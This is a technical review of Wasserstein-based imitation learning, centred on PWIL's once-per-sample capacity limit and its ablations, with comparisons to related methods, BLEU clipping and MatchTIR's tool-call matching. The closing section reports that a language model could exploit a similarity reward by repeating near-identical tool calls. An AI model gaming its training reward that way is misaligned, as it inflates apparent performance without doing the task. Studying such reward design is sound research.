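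PWIL can make the same mistake in this example after a smaller sampling accident. Suppose the two states are far apart, and 55 of 100 demonstrations spend their remaining steps in state 2. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that lands in state 2 gets about 550 good matches before it uses up the samples there, while an agent that lands in state 1 gets about 450. When an episode starts in state 2, the expert's action therefore earns about 500 on average and the other action earns about 550. Taking an unfamiliar first action can lose the agent at most one step's reward.

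The learner in the theorem stops once its frequencies match the data, but PWIL's agent has no such stopping point, because PWIL scores each episode separately and state 2 always gives a higher reward. Even with only 51 demonstrations in state 2, the other action gets about 10 more reward, so the agent would take it every time. State 2 has an excess of demonstrations in about 46% of datasets of 100. Replays would shrink the excess, but PWIL would then reward the two actions almost equally, with only the match at the first step favouring the expert's.

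More demonstrations reduce the differences between branches that arise by chance, but not those that reflect the expert's actual behavior. If the expert takes the left branch of the fork three times out of four, a perfect left run earns 1.86 and a perfect right run earns 0.22, so an agent free to choose would always go left, unlike the expert. Those returns are the same with 4 demonstrations as with 4,000, because each step's mass and each branch's share of the pool stay the same.

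## Experiments that remove or replace the capacity limit

The most direct test of PWIL's capacity limit is still a 2020 experiment by Dadashi and colleagues. They compared the full method with PWIL-support, a version with no limit on how much mass can be matched to each demonstration sample, on their six simulated tasks. They trained both versions with 10 random seeds, for 2.5 million steps on Humanoid and one million on the other tasks. The score was the task's own reward, averaged over 10 episodes per seed.

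Performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), but Dadashi and colleagues reported no significant drop on Hopper, Humanoid or Reacher. They therefore overstate the result when they call pop-outs "sine qua non", or indispensable, for recovering the expert's behaviour. They name no statistical test, so "significant" may only mean that the difference looked large next to the spread between seeds.

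The paper's formula for PWIL-support almost certainly contains a slip. It allows each step to place at most 1/T of mass, where the full method requires exactly 1/T. Placing no mass would then minimize the objective, and every behaviour would earn the maximum reward. In the paper's text, the support reward has holes of infinite capacity, so each step sends all its mass to its nearest sample.

### What a drop in return can show

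The scores measure how well the agent did the task, not how often it revisited states. A low score on HalfCheetah could come from an agent that stands still at the start, one that runs slowly, or one that ends up on its back.

One could measure the excess directly by assigning each agent step to its nearest sample and adding up the share of steps above each sample's capacity. In the five-position corridor, the excess is 80% for standing at position 1, 60% for going back and forth between positions 1 and 2, and zero for following the expert. New episodes from the expert would give a baseline, since even a perfect run goes slightly over some capacities when the demonstration keeps only one step in 20. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, where they record a walking robot's forward speed and how far its leg joints swing, because a robot that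 only stands can also avoid falling.

Running is an awkward test of revisiting because a good runner goes through the same states with every stride. The state includes speeds, so an agent can stay close to samples from full-speed running only by running. It can collect reward without running mainly near samples where the expert was slow or still, such as those at the start of the recording. If the expert reaches full speed within 40 steps, one subsampled demonstration contains only about two such samples. On Hopper and Humanoid, agents may not have learned to stay near them. In Reacher, an expert that gets to the target quickly spends most of the episode holding the arm there, so matching most samples repeatedly still rewards the right behaviour.

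Removing the limit should also help PWIL-support, because its reward then depends only on the current state and action, not on a hidden record of which samples have been used up. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of the limit minus the harm from this hidden record. Performance did not clearly drop on three tasks, which could mean that neither effect matters there or that the two cancel out.

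PWIL-support was also at a disadvantage because Dadashi and colleagues kept the full method's settings for every variant, including β = 5. Without a capacity limit, the nearest sample is always available, so the reward at each step is at least as high as with the limit, and a different β might have suited PWIL-support better.

### Demonstrations stored at maximum reward

PWIL-support changes only the reward formula, so its agent would also have started with the 50,000 stored demonstration pairs labelled with the maximum reward. An agent can learn to imitate from these pairs alone, so PWIL-support is more than a plain support reward. Dadashi and colleagues describe an earlier method, Soft Q Imitation Learning, that gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every agent step a reward of 0, without measuring distance.

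In the corridor, the support reward is the same for standing at position 1 as for stepping forward. An agent that starts with an empty store may find standing first and never learn the value of stepping forward. If the store is prefilled with expert pairs, the critic is trained from the start on the expert's forward step at position 1, which gets the maximum reward. The two actions still tie, but the agent now has a demonstrated alternative to standing still. Prefilling could therefore make the capacity limit look less important than it is.

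In the full method, the stored pair for a used-up sample still carries the full reward. But that reward is for the expert's action of moving on, so it does not directly encourage the agent to wait.

The stored pairs have less influence as the agent adds its own steps. If the program draws steps from the store at random, then after the agent has taken 50,000 steps, about half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations. By 950,000 steps the share is 5%, or about 13 of the 256 steps in a batch. The store holds one million steps. If it discards the oldest first, the Humanoid agent loses the stored pairs well before the halfway point of its 2.5 million steps, and its later batches contain only its own steps.

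Dadashi and colleagues also trained a version named PWIL-nofill, which keeps the limit and starts with an empty store. Together the two variants cover three of the four possible combinations:

| | With prefilling | Without prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| With the capacity limit | Full PWIL | PWIL-nofill: significant drop on Walker2d and Ant |
| Without the capacity limit | PWIL-support: significant drop on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah | No reported result |

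The untested combination is the one closest to the support reward in the corridor. Without that result, it is unclear whether prefilling hides part of the capacity limit's benefit or is responsible for part of it.

HalfCheetah is the most informative task in this table. Performance on Ant and Walker2d fell when either component was missing, which might only show that the full recipe was well tuned for those tasks. On HalfCheetah, performance fell significantly only without the capacity limit. A reward for staying upright might explain the drop on Ant or Walker2d, but not on HalfCheetah, where episodes always run to full length because the simulation doesn't end them after a fall.

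Whether prefilling was needed also depended on the learning algorithm. The main experiments used D4PG, which trains a critic and a policy together. When Dadashi and colleagues switched to a similar algorithm, SAC, they left out prefilling. With a third, TD3, they prefilled only 1,000 pairs on Reacher, Hopper and Walker2d, and none on the other tasks. Both alternatives reached roughly the expert's level on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher. So Ant doesn't always require prefilling, although D4PG did much worse there without it. On Walker2d, some seeds came close to the expert and others failed. All these runs kept the capacity limit, so they show that it can work without prefilling, but they don't test removing both.

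### How close the greedy coupling came to the optimum

After each evaluation episode, Dadashi and colleagues used an exact solver to compute the Wasserstein distance between the agent's state-action pairs and the demonstrations. They plotted it next to the upper bound given by the greedy coupling, and the two were close. Greedy matching is far from optimal on layouts where each gap is twice the one before, but such layouts evidently did not dominate these episodes.

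A greedy total close to the minimum is weaker evidence about the rewards for individual steps. Suppose the demonstration samples are at positions 0 and 1, and the agent visits 2 and then 3. The greedy coupling matches these steps at distances of 1 and 3, while another coupling matches each at a distance of 2. Both totals are 4, the minimum, so the bound is tight. But with α = β = 1, the greedy rewards are 0.37 and 0.05, while the other coupling gives 0.14 for each step.

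Dadashi and colleagues also used the same distance to compare PWIL with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the adversarial method of Kostrikov and colleagues. With 11 demonstrations, PWIL ended closer to the expert on four tasks, about equally close on HalfCheetah, and further away on Reacher. The advantage on Humanoid is weak evidence about the matching rule, because the adversarial method hardly learned that task. Only seven of the 729 combinations of settings they tried for that method scored above 1,000 on Humanoid, where an agent that simply stands scores about 5,000.

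The Wasserstein distance would have been a better test of PWIL-support than the task's reward, since an agent that spends too long in one place can't get a low distance. Dadashi and colleagues report this distance for full PWIL and the adversarial method, but they evaluate the variants only by task reward.

### Runs by other groups

Other groups have since run PWIL several times, mostly as a baseline for new methods. An early example, *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), trained a PWIL agent on Hopper and found that its steps earned a different distribution of PWIL rewards from the expert's. Adding a planner that looks a few steps ahead and uses the same reward to pick actions improved the agent's performance under noise in its motors or in the simulation. The reward evidently contained useful information that the trained policy had not learned to use. However, this finding is about learning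 from the reward, and the study kept the capacity limit throughout.

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, built a common test bench for imitation methods. They did not include PWIL in that comparison, but a version was later added to their code library. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) runs PWIL from that library, and *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) also cites the library for its PWIL baseline. These papers compare complete methods, which differ in far more than how often a sample can be matched.

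The most useful recent scores come from *FOCUS* (October 2026), which tested PWIL in a different simulator with eight demonstrations that record states but not actions. Over six seeds, PWIL averaged 78% of the expert's return on Hopper, 35% on Ant and 40% on Humanoid. On a second humanoid, driven by 152 simulated muscles, it reached only 9%.

These results are much weaker than the near-expert running that Dadashi and colleagues reported, but the two set-ups differ in several ways. *FOCUS* used SAC as the learner. Its demonstrations also lacked actions, so they couldn't be used to fill the agent's store at the start, because each stored step needs an action. The lack of prefilling might explain the low score on Ant, since Dadashi and colleagues saw a drop without it, but their own SAC agent did well on Ant without prefilling. The missing actions, the new simulator and the different settings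 may all have contributed.

### Matching after the episode ends

Computing the optimal coupling once the episode is over keeps the capacity limit and drops only the requirement to match each step immediately.

For an agent that never moves, the choice of coupling can't change the total distance, because all of the agent's mass is in one place and every sample has to receive its share from there. In the corridor, an agent standing at position 1 has a total distance of 10 position units under the greedy coupling, the optimal coupling or any other. The coupling only changes how that total is divided among the steps.

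The greedy coupling gives the successive steps at position 1 distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Many optimal-coupling solvers smooth the problem, which spreads mass evenly between equally good plans. Every step at position 1 then gets an average distance of 2. With α = β = 1, the return falls from 1.57 to 0.68, and the first step of standing earns the same reward as the last.

Spreading the coupling evenly addresses a weakness that discounting creates in PWIL. When an expert rests for the first 500 of 1,000 steps and then works, PWIL gives an agent that rests throughout more than 99% of the maximum discounted return. Suppose a match between resting and working earns exp(−4), or about 0.02. An evenly spread coupling matches each of the agent's steps half to the expert's resting states and half to its working states, so each step earns exp(−2) and the agent gets about 14% of the maximum. The drawback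 is that the first 500 steps, which copied the expert exactly, lose reward because of what the agent did later.

In 2023, Luo and colleagues found that offline learning from their optimal-coupling reward labels, computed with a single demonstration, matched learning from the task's true reward on standard datasets. The labels are therefore informative, but the experiment is a weak test of revisiting the same states because an offline learner can't explore.

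The online manipulation experiments by Dong and colleagues are a much better test of the capacity limit. Agents trained with the support reward never succeeded, while those trained with an optimal coupling succeeded at least some of the time on every task. Removing the limit from an optimal coupling gives the support reward, so the comparison isolates its effect if both versions used the same distance and reward scale. Manipulation also has a start, several stages and an end, unlike running, so an agent has more to gain from loitering. But these results don't show that PWIL's greedy coupling would do as well as the optimal one.

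*FOCUS* directly compares greedy and optimal matching by testing PWIL alongside OOPS, a 2024 method that computes a smoothed optimal coupling over each full episode. The table gives the share of the expert's return that each method reached. The last two columns cover versions of FOCUS itself, which the next part explains.

| Task | PWIL, greedy coupling | OOPS, optimal coupling | FOCUS, matching step by step | FOCUS, optimal coupling in short windows |
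|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Humanoid | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Muscle-driven humanoid | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The optimal coupling did far better than the greedy coupling on Ant and far worse on Humanoid. These results don't show which coupling is better, because OOPS used a different learning algorithm, larger networks and every recorded step of the demonstrations, while PWIL used one step in 20. The optimal coupling's score of 1% on Humanoid suggests that the agent never began to learn, which could happen with either coupling.

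### Limiting when a match can happen

Another group of methods restricts when a demonstration step can be matched. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) introduces TemporalOT, which applies a mask to the coupling. The mask is a table of weights between 0 and 1, one for each pair of agent step and demonstration step. If every weight is 1, the reward is the ordinary optimal-coupling reward. If only the weights near the diagonal are above 0, an agent step can match only demonstration steps from about the same time.

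A mask of this kind prevents the agent from matching an early demonstration sample late in the episode, or a late one early. It therefore also partly penalizes visiting the right states in the wrong order. For the agent that never brings the parcel back, a band of one step either way raises the total distance from 0 to 4. For the reason given above, the mask doesn't increase the total distance for an agent that stands still.

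*FOCUS* contains a fairly clean test of how strict the timing should be. It splits the agent's episode into 32-step windows and compares each with eight randomly chosen stretches of the demonstrations, giving more weight to the stretches that fit well. One version matches each step of the window to the step at the same position in the stretch, which amounts to a band of zero width. The other version uses an optimal coupling within the window. Both use the same distance, reward formula and learning algorithm.

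The version with free timing scored higher on all four tasks (last two columns of the table). The 95% confidence intervals were clearly separate on three tasks and overlapped slightly on Ant. Strict timing therefore lowered scores, even with windows this short and eight stretches to choose from. All four tasks involve running or hopping, where an agent can easily be at a different point in its stride than the demonstration. A task whose stages have to happen in order might give a different result.

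Both versions also replace the limit per episode with a limit per window. Each demonstration step has a fixed mass within a 32-step window. All of the mass is available again when the next window begins, so an agent can match the same stretch repeatedly for the rest of the episode. This is desirable for a runner, but a robot that has to pick up a cup and pour from it could repeat the first movement indefinitely. *FOCUS* acknowledges that matching a short stretch doesn't ensure that the agent covers every stage in the right order, and it leaves non-repeating tasks for future work.

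ORCA, a 2025 method that William Huey and colleagues presented in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, deals with that problem directly. *FOCUS* describes ORCA's reward as covering the frames of a demonstration in order. A simple rule like this, though not ORCA's own formula, would give a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches the next sample it hasn't yet covered. In the corridor, standing at position 1 earns 1, going back and forth between 1 and 2 earns 2, and walking to 3 and stopping earns 3. Revisiting a position earns nothing, not even the partial credit that PWIL gives for nearby samples.

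Under such a rule, an agent that waits and then completes the task loses no reward as long as it has enough steps left, while in PWIL the wait uses up mass that later steps need. But because the order is strict, an agent that starts at position 3 earns nothing until it goes back to position 1, even if the goal is at position 5. The rule also depends on history, because the agent has to know which sample comes next.

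A reward can make the agent cover the demonstration without enforcing order or limiting mass. *FOCUS* also tested ILD, which adds the distance from each agent step to the nearest demonstrated state and the distance from each demonstrated state to the nearest agent step. The second distance forces the agent to go everywhere the expert went, but one visit to each place is enough. With 10 steps in the corridor, an agent could stand at position 1 for six steps, then walk to 5, and have a total distance of zero. ILD reached 71% of the expert's return on Humanoid but only 9% on Ant. When *FOCUS* gave every method the same computing time instead of the same number of steps, ILD had the highest average on Ant, so even this large gap reflects how the methods learn as much as what they reward.

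### Penalising repetition across episodes

The limit can also be softer. Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), a method from 2018, rewards an agent step for resembling the expert's steps and subtracts a penalty for resembling the agent's own:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} k(x, x^e_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x, x_j)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's state-action pair, $x^e_i$ are the expert's M pairs, $x_j$ are the N pairs in the agent's latest batch, and $k$ is a similarity that is highest when two pairs are identical. An agent that stays in one place produces very similar pairs at every step, so the penalty is large.

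In the corridor, with $k$ taken as exp(−distance), following the expert exactly earns 0 because the two terms cancel at every step. Standing at position 3 earns about −3, and at position 1 about −3.4. Without the penalty in the second term, following the expert earns 1.80 and standing at position 3 earns 2.01, because position 3 is closest on average to all the samples, so the best behaviour would be to stop in the middle of the demonstration.

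Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank made this penalty optional and used an automatic search to choose whether to apply it, with 20 trials for each method on each task. On two of the four tasks, the best trial had the penalty switched off. This agrees with the uneven results for PWIL-support, where a reward that should favour loitering did no visible harm for some simulated bodies. But the 20 trials varied several settings at once, so the best trials could have had the penalty off by chance. The search also chose settings using the task's own reward, which a real imitator wouldn't have.

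They also compared GMMIL with two rewards that have no limit on repetition. One is Random Expert Distillation, the method of Wang and colleagues. The other, disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL), trains a policy to copy the expert and rewards the agent where random variants of that policy agree on what to do. GAIL, an early adversarial method, is here for comparison. The scores are averages over five seeds:

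| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| Random Expert Distillation | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |

GMMIL had the highest average of these methods on every task, and the gap was largest on HalfCheetah, where PWIL also needed its limit. The missing limit is only one of several possible reasons for the low scores. GAIL also discourages repetition but did badly on HalfCheetah, the methods measure similarity in different ways, and GMMIL ran without the penalty on half the tasks. GMMIL also needs a lot of computing resources, which grow with the number of expert pairs times the number of agent pairs. On Hopper it used about 14.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 1 for Random Expert Distillation.

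*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) balances visits by choosing goals. The agent learns to reach whichever demonstrated state the program picks as its goal. The program models where the agent usually goes, and picks a demonstrated state more often if the agent rarely visits it. Suppose an agent in the corridor spends 80% of its time at position 1 and 5% at each of the other positions. If the program picked goals in inverse proportion to these shares, it would choose position 1 about 1.5% of the time and each of the others about 25%.

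This gives the agent a reason to leave a place it visits too often, which the support reward doesn't. But the correction works on averages over many episodes, as in adversarial methods. An agent could spend one whole episode at the charger and the next at the bench, and the averages would show no imbalance. GMMIL's penalty has the same problem when its batch covers several episodes. PWIL penalizes the excess within the episode where it happens. So far, no published experiment has compared correcting across episodes with correcting within each one while holding everything else fixed.

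## Experiments with different numbers and kinds of demonstrations

PWIL's main benchmark varies the number of demonstrations but hardly varies their content. For each of the six simulated tasks, Dadashi and colleagues trained an expert agent on the task's true reward and recorded its episodes. The imitating agents learned from 1, 4 or 11 of these recordings, as in earlier tests of Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), Kostrikov and colleagues' adversarial method.

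### One, four and eleven demonstrations

Dadashi and colleagues trained and scored the agents as in the PWIL-support comparison. They trained each agent for one million steps (2.5 million on Humanoid) and tested it every 10,000 steps with exploration noise switched off. They again kept one in every 20 recorded steps of the demonstrations on every task except Reacher.

The two baselines were DAC and behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions. On Humanoid with one demonstration, the cloning network had about 57,000 weights and only 50 state-action pairs to learn from. The subsampling puts cloning at a deliberate disadvantage, so the comparison with DAC is more informative. Dadashi and colleagues give one verdict per task, covering the runs with 1 and with 11 demonstrations:

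| Task | Higher final score | Fewer steps to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PWIL | about equal |
| Ant | PWIL | DAC |
| HalfCheetah | PWIL | DAC |
| Walker2d | about equal | about equal |
| Humanoid | PWIL | no verdict, as DAC performed poorly |
| Reacher | DAC | DAC |

The most striking result is still on Humanoid, where agents trained with PWIL on a single demonstration, cut down to 50 samples, learned to run and scored above 7,000 on average. Dadashi and colleagues describe PWIL as the first method to do this consistently.

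On Ant and HalfCheetah, PWIL reached a higher final score but DAC learned faster. This complicates the advice from Dadashi and Hussenot, who recommend PWIL for tasks where practice is limited, such as those on a real robot. They argue this partly because DAC's classifier has many settings to tune, and testing each one takes more practice. But PWIL needed tuning too. Dadashi and colleagues tried four values for each of two learning rates, three noise levels and four update intervals, in addition to searching over α and β.

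They also trained PWIL-state, a version that compares only states and doesn't use the expert's actions. It learned "non-trivial behaviors" on all six tasks, which is a much weaker claim than matching the expert. Without the actions, the replay buffer can't be prefilled with demonstrations, so any drop in performance could come from comparing only states or from starting with an empty buffer.

### Why Reacher might be different

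Dadashi and colleagues do not explain the poor result on Reacher. It may be because Reacher is the only one of the six tasks with a new goal in every episode. The target appears at a random point within 0.2 metres of the arm's base, and its position is part of the state. Eleven demonstrations therefore usually show eleven different targets, while the agent has only one target per episode.

This resembles a fork with eleven branches. The samples from any one demonstration can be matched to only about 4.5 of the agent's 50 steps, so even if the agent moves perfectly, most of its steps have to be matched to demonstrations with other targets. Two random targets typically differ by about 2 units of standardised distance. Reacher has 11 state dimensions and 2 action dimensions, so with β = 5 that difference alone cuts the reward to about 6% of its maximum. The loss is smaller when the targets are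 close together.

The branches do overlap in one part of the state, the gap between the fingertip and the target. This gap shrinks towards zero in every demonstration, so reaching the target improves the match with all of them.

With a single demonstration, the target never moves, so its coordinates have a standard deviation of zero and computing the standardised distance would mean dividing by zero. The program therefore has to treat these coordinates specially. If it leaves them in metres, a wrong target adds at most 0.4 to the distance and hardly affects the reward.

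All of this is conjecture, and the near-expert Reacher scores of the SAC and TD3 agents are evidence against it. The PWIL reward was evidently good enough for those agents, so the weak result may be due more to D4PG than to the changing target.

### Does a repeating stride make one demonstration enough?

The other five tasks involve running, walking or hopping, and a single demonstration of them may be unusually informative because the movement repeats. Suppose a Humanoid expert's stride takes 33 timesteps, or about half a second. Samples taken 20 timesteps apart would then cover all 33 points in the stride after 33 samples, so the 50 samples in one demonstration would describe the whole stride. If the stride took exactly 40 timesteps, they would show only two points in it. Real strides vary a little, which spreads the samples out.

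If a demonstration follows a path that never repeats, a step missing from the recording won't appear later in it. Starting positions also matter less for runners, because each episode begins in nearly the same posture. These are conjectures about why one demonstration was enough, and Dadashi and colleagues did not test them.

Some later results support the idea that subsampled running data remain informative. When *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* kept one in ten of the expert's state pairs, its average score over Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant fell only from 99.1 to 96.3. That method learns its reward adversarially, so the result is not evidence about PWIL's matching.

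Zou and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid robot to walk from a single seven-second clip. They learned the reward from a transport coupling between the clip and many parallel episodes. When episodes started from poses in the clip, the robot walked stably at 0.73 metres per second. When they started from the robot's default pose, it walked at only 0.34 metres per second and fell in 129 of 1,024 test episodes. They trained only one seed per method.

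In *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning*, Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2022) report the closest test of PWIL on a path that doesn't repeat. Their agent steers a car through a two-dimensional maze. The car always moves forward at the same speed, so it can loiter only by circling. They ran PWIL with its original code and settings on ten demonstrations, one at a time, with three seeds each. PWIL did not solve the maze within one million steps. Their own method, which divides the demonstration into short stretches and practises each one, needed at most 100,000 steps.

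The conjecture predicts this failure, but there are other possible causes. Behavioural cloning failed too, and so did Backplay, which starts the agent near the end of the demonstration and gradually moves the start backwards. Backplay rewards only reaching the end, so its failure suggests that the maze is hard to learn whatever the reward. Chenu and colleagues attribute their method's success mainly to its short practice runs, whereas PWIL's episodes have a fixed length. Their method could also restart the car at chosen points along the demonstration, while PWIL always began at the entrance. PWIL also used settings from tasks where the agent learns to run. Chenu and colleagues claim an improvement of several orders of magnitude over PWIL, but they stopped PWIL at one million steps, so the maze results establish only a factor of ten.

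By contrast, Luo and colleagues got good results offline with a single demonstration, which they used to assign rewards to recorded episodes of a four-legged robot crossing mazes. Over six datasets, an agent trained on these rewards scored a total of 384 points, against 378 for one trained on the true reward. One demonstration can therefore be informative enough when the data already contain useful routes. This suggests that the problem in the car maze was more likely exploration than a lack of information in the demonstration, although the two experiments also used different couplings and distances.

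Luo and colleagues also compared 1 with 10 separately matched demonstrations on nine running and hopping datasets. With optimal matching, the total score rose only from 685.5 to 694.3, an average of less than one point per dataset, so one demonstration worked nearly as well as ten for these gaits. Using the true reward gave 692.4. Two other labelling methods gained about 30 and 81 points from the extra demonstrations but still scored much lower. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the mazes, where extra demonstrations could add new routes.

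### A door that moves between episodes

The door-opening task is a better test of demonstrations that differ from the agent's situation. A simulated hand has to open a door whose position changes in every episode. Dadashi and colleagues used 25 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. They kept only the images, each 84 by 84 pixels, so the reward did not compare joint angles or actions.

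To measure distance between images, they trained a network with temporal cycle-consistency learning. This method takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in another, and then searches the first video for the frame most similar to that one. Training adjusts the network so that the second search returns the original frame. Frames from the same stage of the task should then get similar numbers, even if the door is in a different place.

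They trained the network on 20 demonstrations and used the other five to choose the best version. Their metric, Kendall's tau, measures how consistently matched frames keep their order from one video to another. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The chosen network scored 0.98 on the training videos and 0.91 on the other five, so about 95% of pairs in those five kept their order.

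The agents trained for 1.5 million steps. Each episode ended after 200 steps or when the door opened, so there were at least 7,500 episodes. The agents learned to open the door consistently across 10 seeds, despite the incentive to wait in front of it.

The result shows that PWIL can give useful rewards when no demonstration has the door in exactly the same place. The agents had practised with thousands of door positions, so the result is weaker evidence of how a trained agent copes with an unfamiliar position. It also does not show how many demonstrations the task needs, because Dadashi and colleagues report results only for the full set of 25.

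The experiment with 25 door-opening videos also doesn't test branching. Every demonstration has the same basic stages: reaching for the handle, turning it and pulling. If the learned distance places the same stage of all 25 videos close together, pooling them does little harm. If every demonstration lasts 200 steps and the program keeps them all, each agent step has to fill 25 samples, and one from each video may be nearby. This is like the shared trunk in the fork calculation, where complete runs lost no reward. Demonstrations that opened the door in different ways would be a harder case, especially if the network could tell them apart.

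Dadashi and colleagues did not run PWIL-support on this task either. Opening a door is a natural test for loitering, since an agent can stop after reaching the handle, but we can't tell from the successful runs whether the capacity limit prevented loitering or the learned distance was enough.

### Experts with different bodies

Sebag and colleagues tested their geometric average against pooling with subsampling on two tasks, Pendulum and CartPole. Each experiment used five experts whose bodies differed from the agent's:

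| Task | What varied | Five experts | Experts' mean | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length | 0.3, 0.5, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Pendulum | Mass | 0.1, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 1.14 | 1 |
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.02 | 0.5 |
| CartPole | Cart mass | 0.001, 0.5, 2.1, 5.0, 8.0 | 3.12 | 1 |

In all four experiments, each run 10 times, averaging gave a higher mean task reward than pooling throughout training, and its results varied less. Sebag and colleagues expect that pooling does worse because it mixes incompatible states into one noisy demonstration.

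In the Pendulum experiments, the agent's length and mass are close to the experts' means. This might favour averaging, because the average of five movements could be close to the right movement for an average body, though not necessarily the same. In CartPole the agent is further from the mean, particularly in cart mass, and averaging still did better. The advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on the agent being close to the experts' means.

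Both versions used sliced transport instead of PWIL's greedy removal of samples. Sliced transport projects all the states onto a random line, sorts the agent's states and the expert's states along it, and matches them in order. It repeats this for 50 lines and averages the results. Each expert sample on a line is matched to exactly one agent step, so both versions have a capacity limit. The experiment therefore compares ways of combining demonstrations and can't show what the limit itself contributes.

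Revisiting states also does little harm in these tasks, because success means holding the pendulum or pole upright for as long as possible. Sebag and colleagues didn't design either task to include a fork. An agent can swing a pendulum up from either side, but they don't report whether their experts chose different sides. They also left out the separate matching that Luo and colleagues use.

### Experiments with forked demonstrations

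Research on demonstrations that contain several ways to act has mostly concerned behavioural cloning. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) defines multimodality as a property of the expert's actions in a given state. A fork where some experts turn left and others turn right is multimodal by this definition, but the states further along each branch may not be, since each may have only one sensible action. PWIL's difficulty arises in these later states, because an agent that has already chosen one branch must still use up samples from the other.

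*VFP* (2025) uses optimal transport to help a robot policy learn all the demonstrated actions. For a given state, it matches a set of actions sampled from the policy with a set of the expert's actions and penalises poor matches. A policy that always turned left would leave the expert's right turns without a close match. *VFP* therefore requires variety across many possible actions from the same state, whereas PWIL requires a single episode to cover the whole pool. But *VFP* applies its penalty directly when training the policy. It has no reward that accumulates over an episode and no samples for the agent to use up, so its results can't show how PWIL would behave at a fork.

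Zou and colleagues come closer to a transport reward with two separate targets, though only in a calculation. A simple reward averages the matched expert states and pays the agent for being near the average. If one matched state has the left leg forward and another has the right leg forward, the average may have both legs together. Their alternative recomputes the matching weights for each state that it scores. With demonstrated states at −5 and 5, the part of their score that compares the agent with the expert is

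$$A(x) = \varepsilon \log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-(x-5)^2/(2\varepsilon)} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-(x+5)^2/(2\varepsilon)}\right)$$

if the two states are equally weighted. Here ε controls how much the matching is smoothed. With ε = 1, the score is about −0.7 at either demonstrated state and −12.5 halfway between them, so the halfway point is the worst place between the two. Once ε exceeds 25, the two peaks merge and the halfway point becomes the best. A transport reward can therefore keep two targets apart, but too much smoothing brings the averaging problem back.

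Zou and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee the same behaviour from their full learned reward, which also corrects for where the agent already spends its time. Their robot experiments used one walking clip, so they covered different phases of a stride rather than different routes.

Zhu and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that pooling very different demonstrations can obscure the separate ways of doing a task, but they cite only the experiment by Sebag and colleagues as evidence. No experiment published through 2026 appears to test the capacity limit by itself on a forked task, so the prediction that PWIL's agents will do badly there is still based on calculation.

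A small maze with two equally long routes would be enough to test how the once-per-episode limit works with pooled demonstrations. One group of agents could learn from pooled demonstrations with the limit, a second from the same pool without it, and a third from separately matched demonstrations with the limit. All three groups would need to use the same distance measure and learning algorithm and start with an empty store. Counting how often agents finish a route, stop partway or cross between routes would be more informative than the average score.

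## One-to-one matching rewards in language-model training

Researchers who score text faced the problem of repeated matches long before PWIL. In 2002, Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, a machine-translation score based on the share of a translation's words that also appear in a human reference translation. In their best-known example, the translation is the word "the" seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words appear in the reference, so the share is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by letting each reference word be matched only once. The reference contains "the" twice, so only two of the seven copies count and the share falls to 2/7.

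When there are several references, BLEU caps each word's count at its highest count in any single reference. A translation can therefore follow one reference and ignore the others without losing credit, whereas PWIL pools its demonstrations and so penalises an agent for following only one. But BLEU's cap doesn't require the translation to match all the words in a reference. The single word "the" would score 1/1, so BLEU needs a separate penalty for short translations.

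### Pairing tool calls

*MatchTIR* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar cap when training language models to use tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its parameters with their values. Each training question comes with a correct answer and a list of reference calls that lead to it.

The method first scores how similar each of the model's calls is to each reference call. The score is 0 if the tool names differ. Otherwise it is

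$$S = \frac{1 + \text{overlap of parameter names} + \text{number of correct values}}{2 + \text{number of reference parameters}}$$

where the overlap is the number of parameter names the two calls share, divided by the number of different names they use between them.

Suppose the reference contains one call for the weather in Paris and one for the weather in Rome, and the model outputs the Paris call three times. Each of these calls has a similarity of 1 to the Paris reference and 2/3 to the Rome reference, because only the city is wrong. If the reward for each call were its highest similarity to any reference call, the three Paris calls would earn a total of 3, while one correct call for each city would earn only 2. Qu and colleagues warn that a model could exploit such a reward by repeatedly calling similar tools.

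Their hard assignment pairs each model call with at most one reference call, and vice versa, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. A paired call earns its similarity, and an unpaired call earns −λ, where they set the penalty λ to 0 in the main experiments. The three Paris calls now earn 1, 2/3 and 0, or 1.67 in total. The 2/3 is partial credit for a city the model never asked about, much like the partial credit an agent in the corridor earns for positions it never visits.

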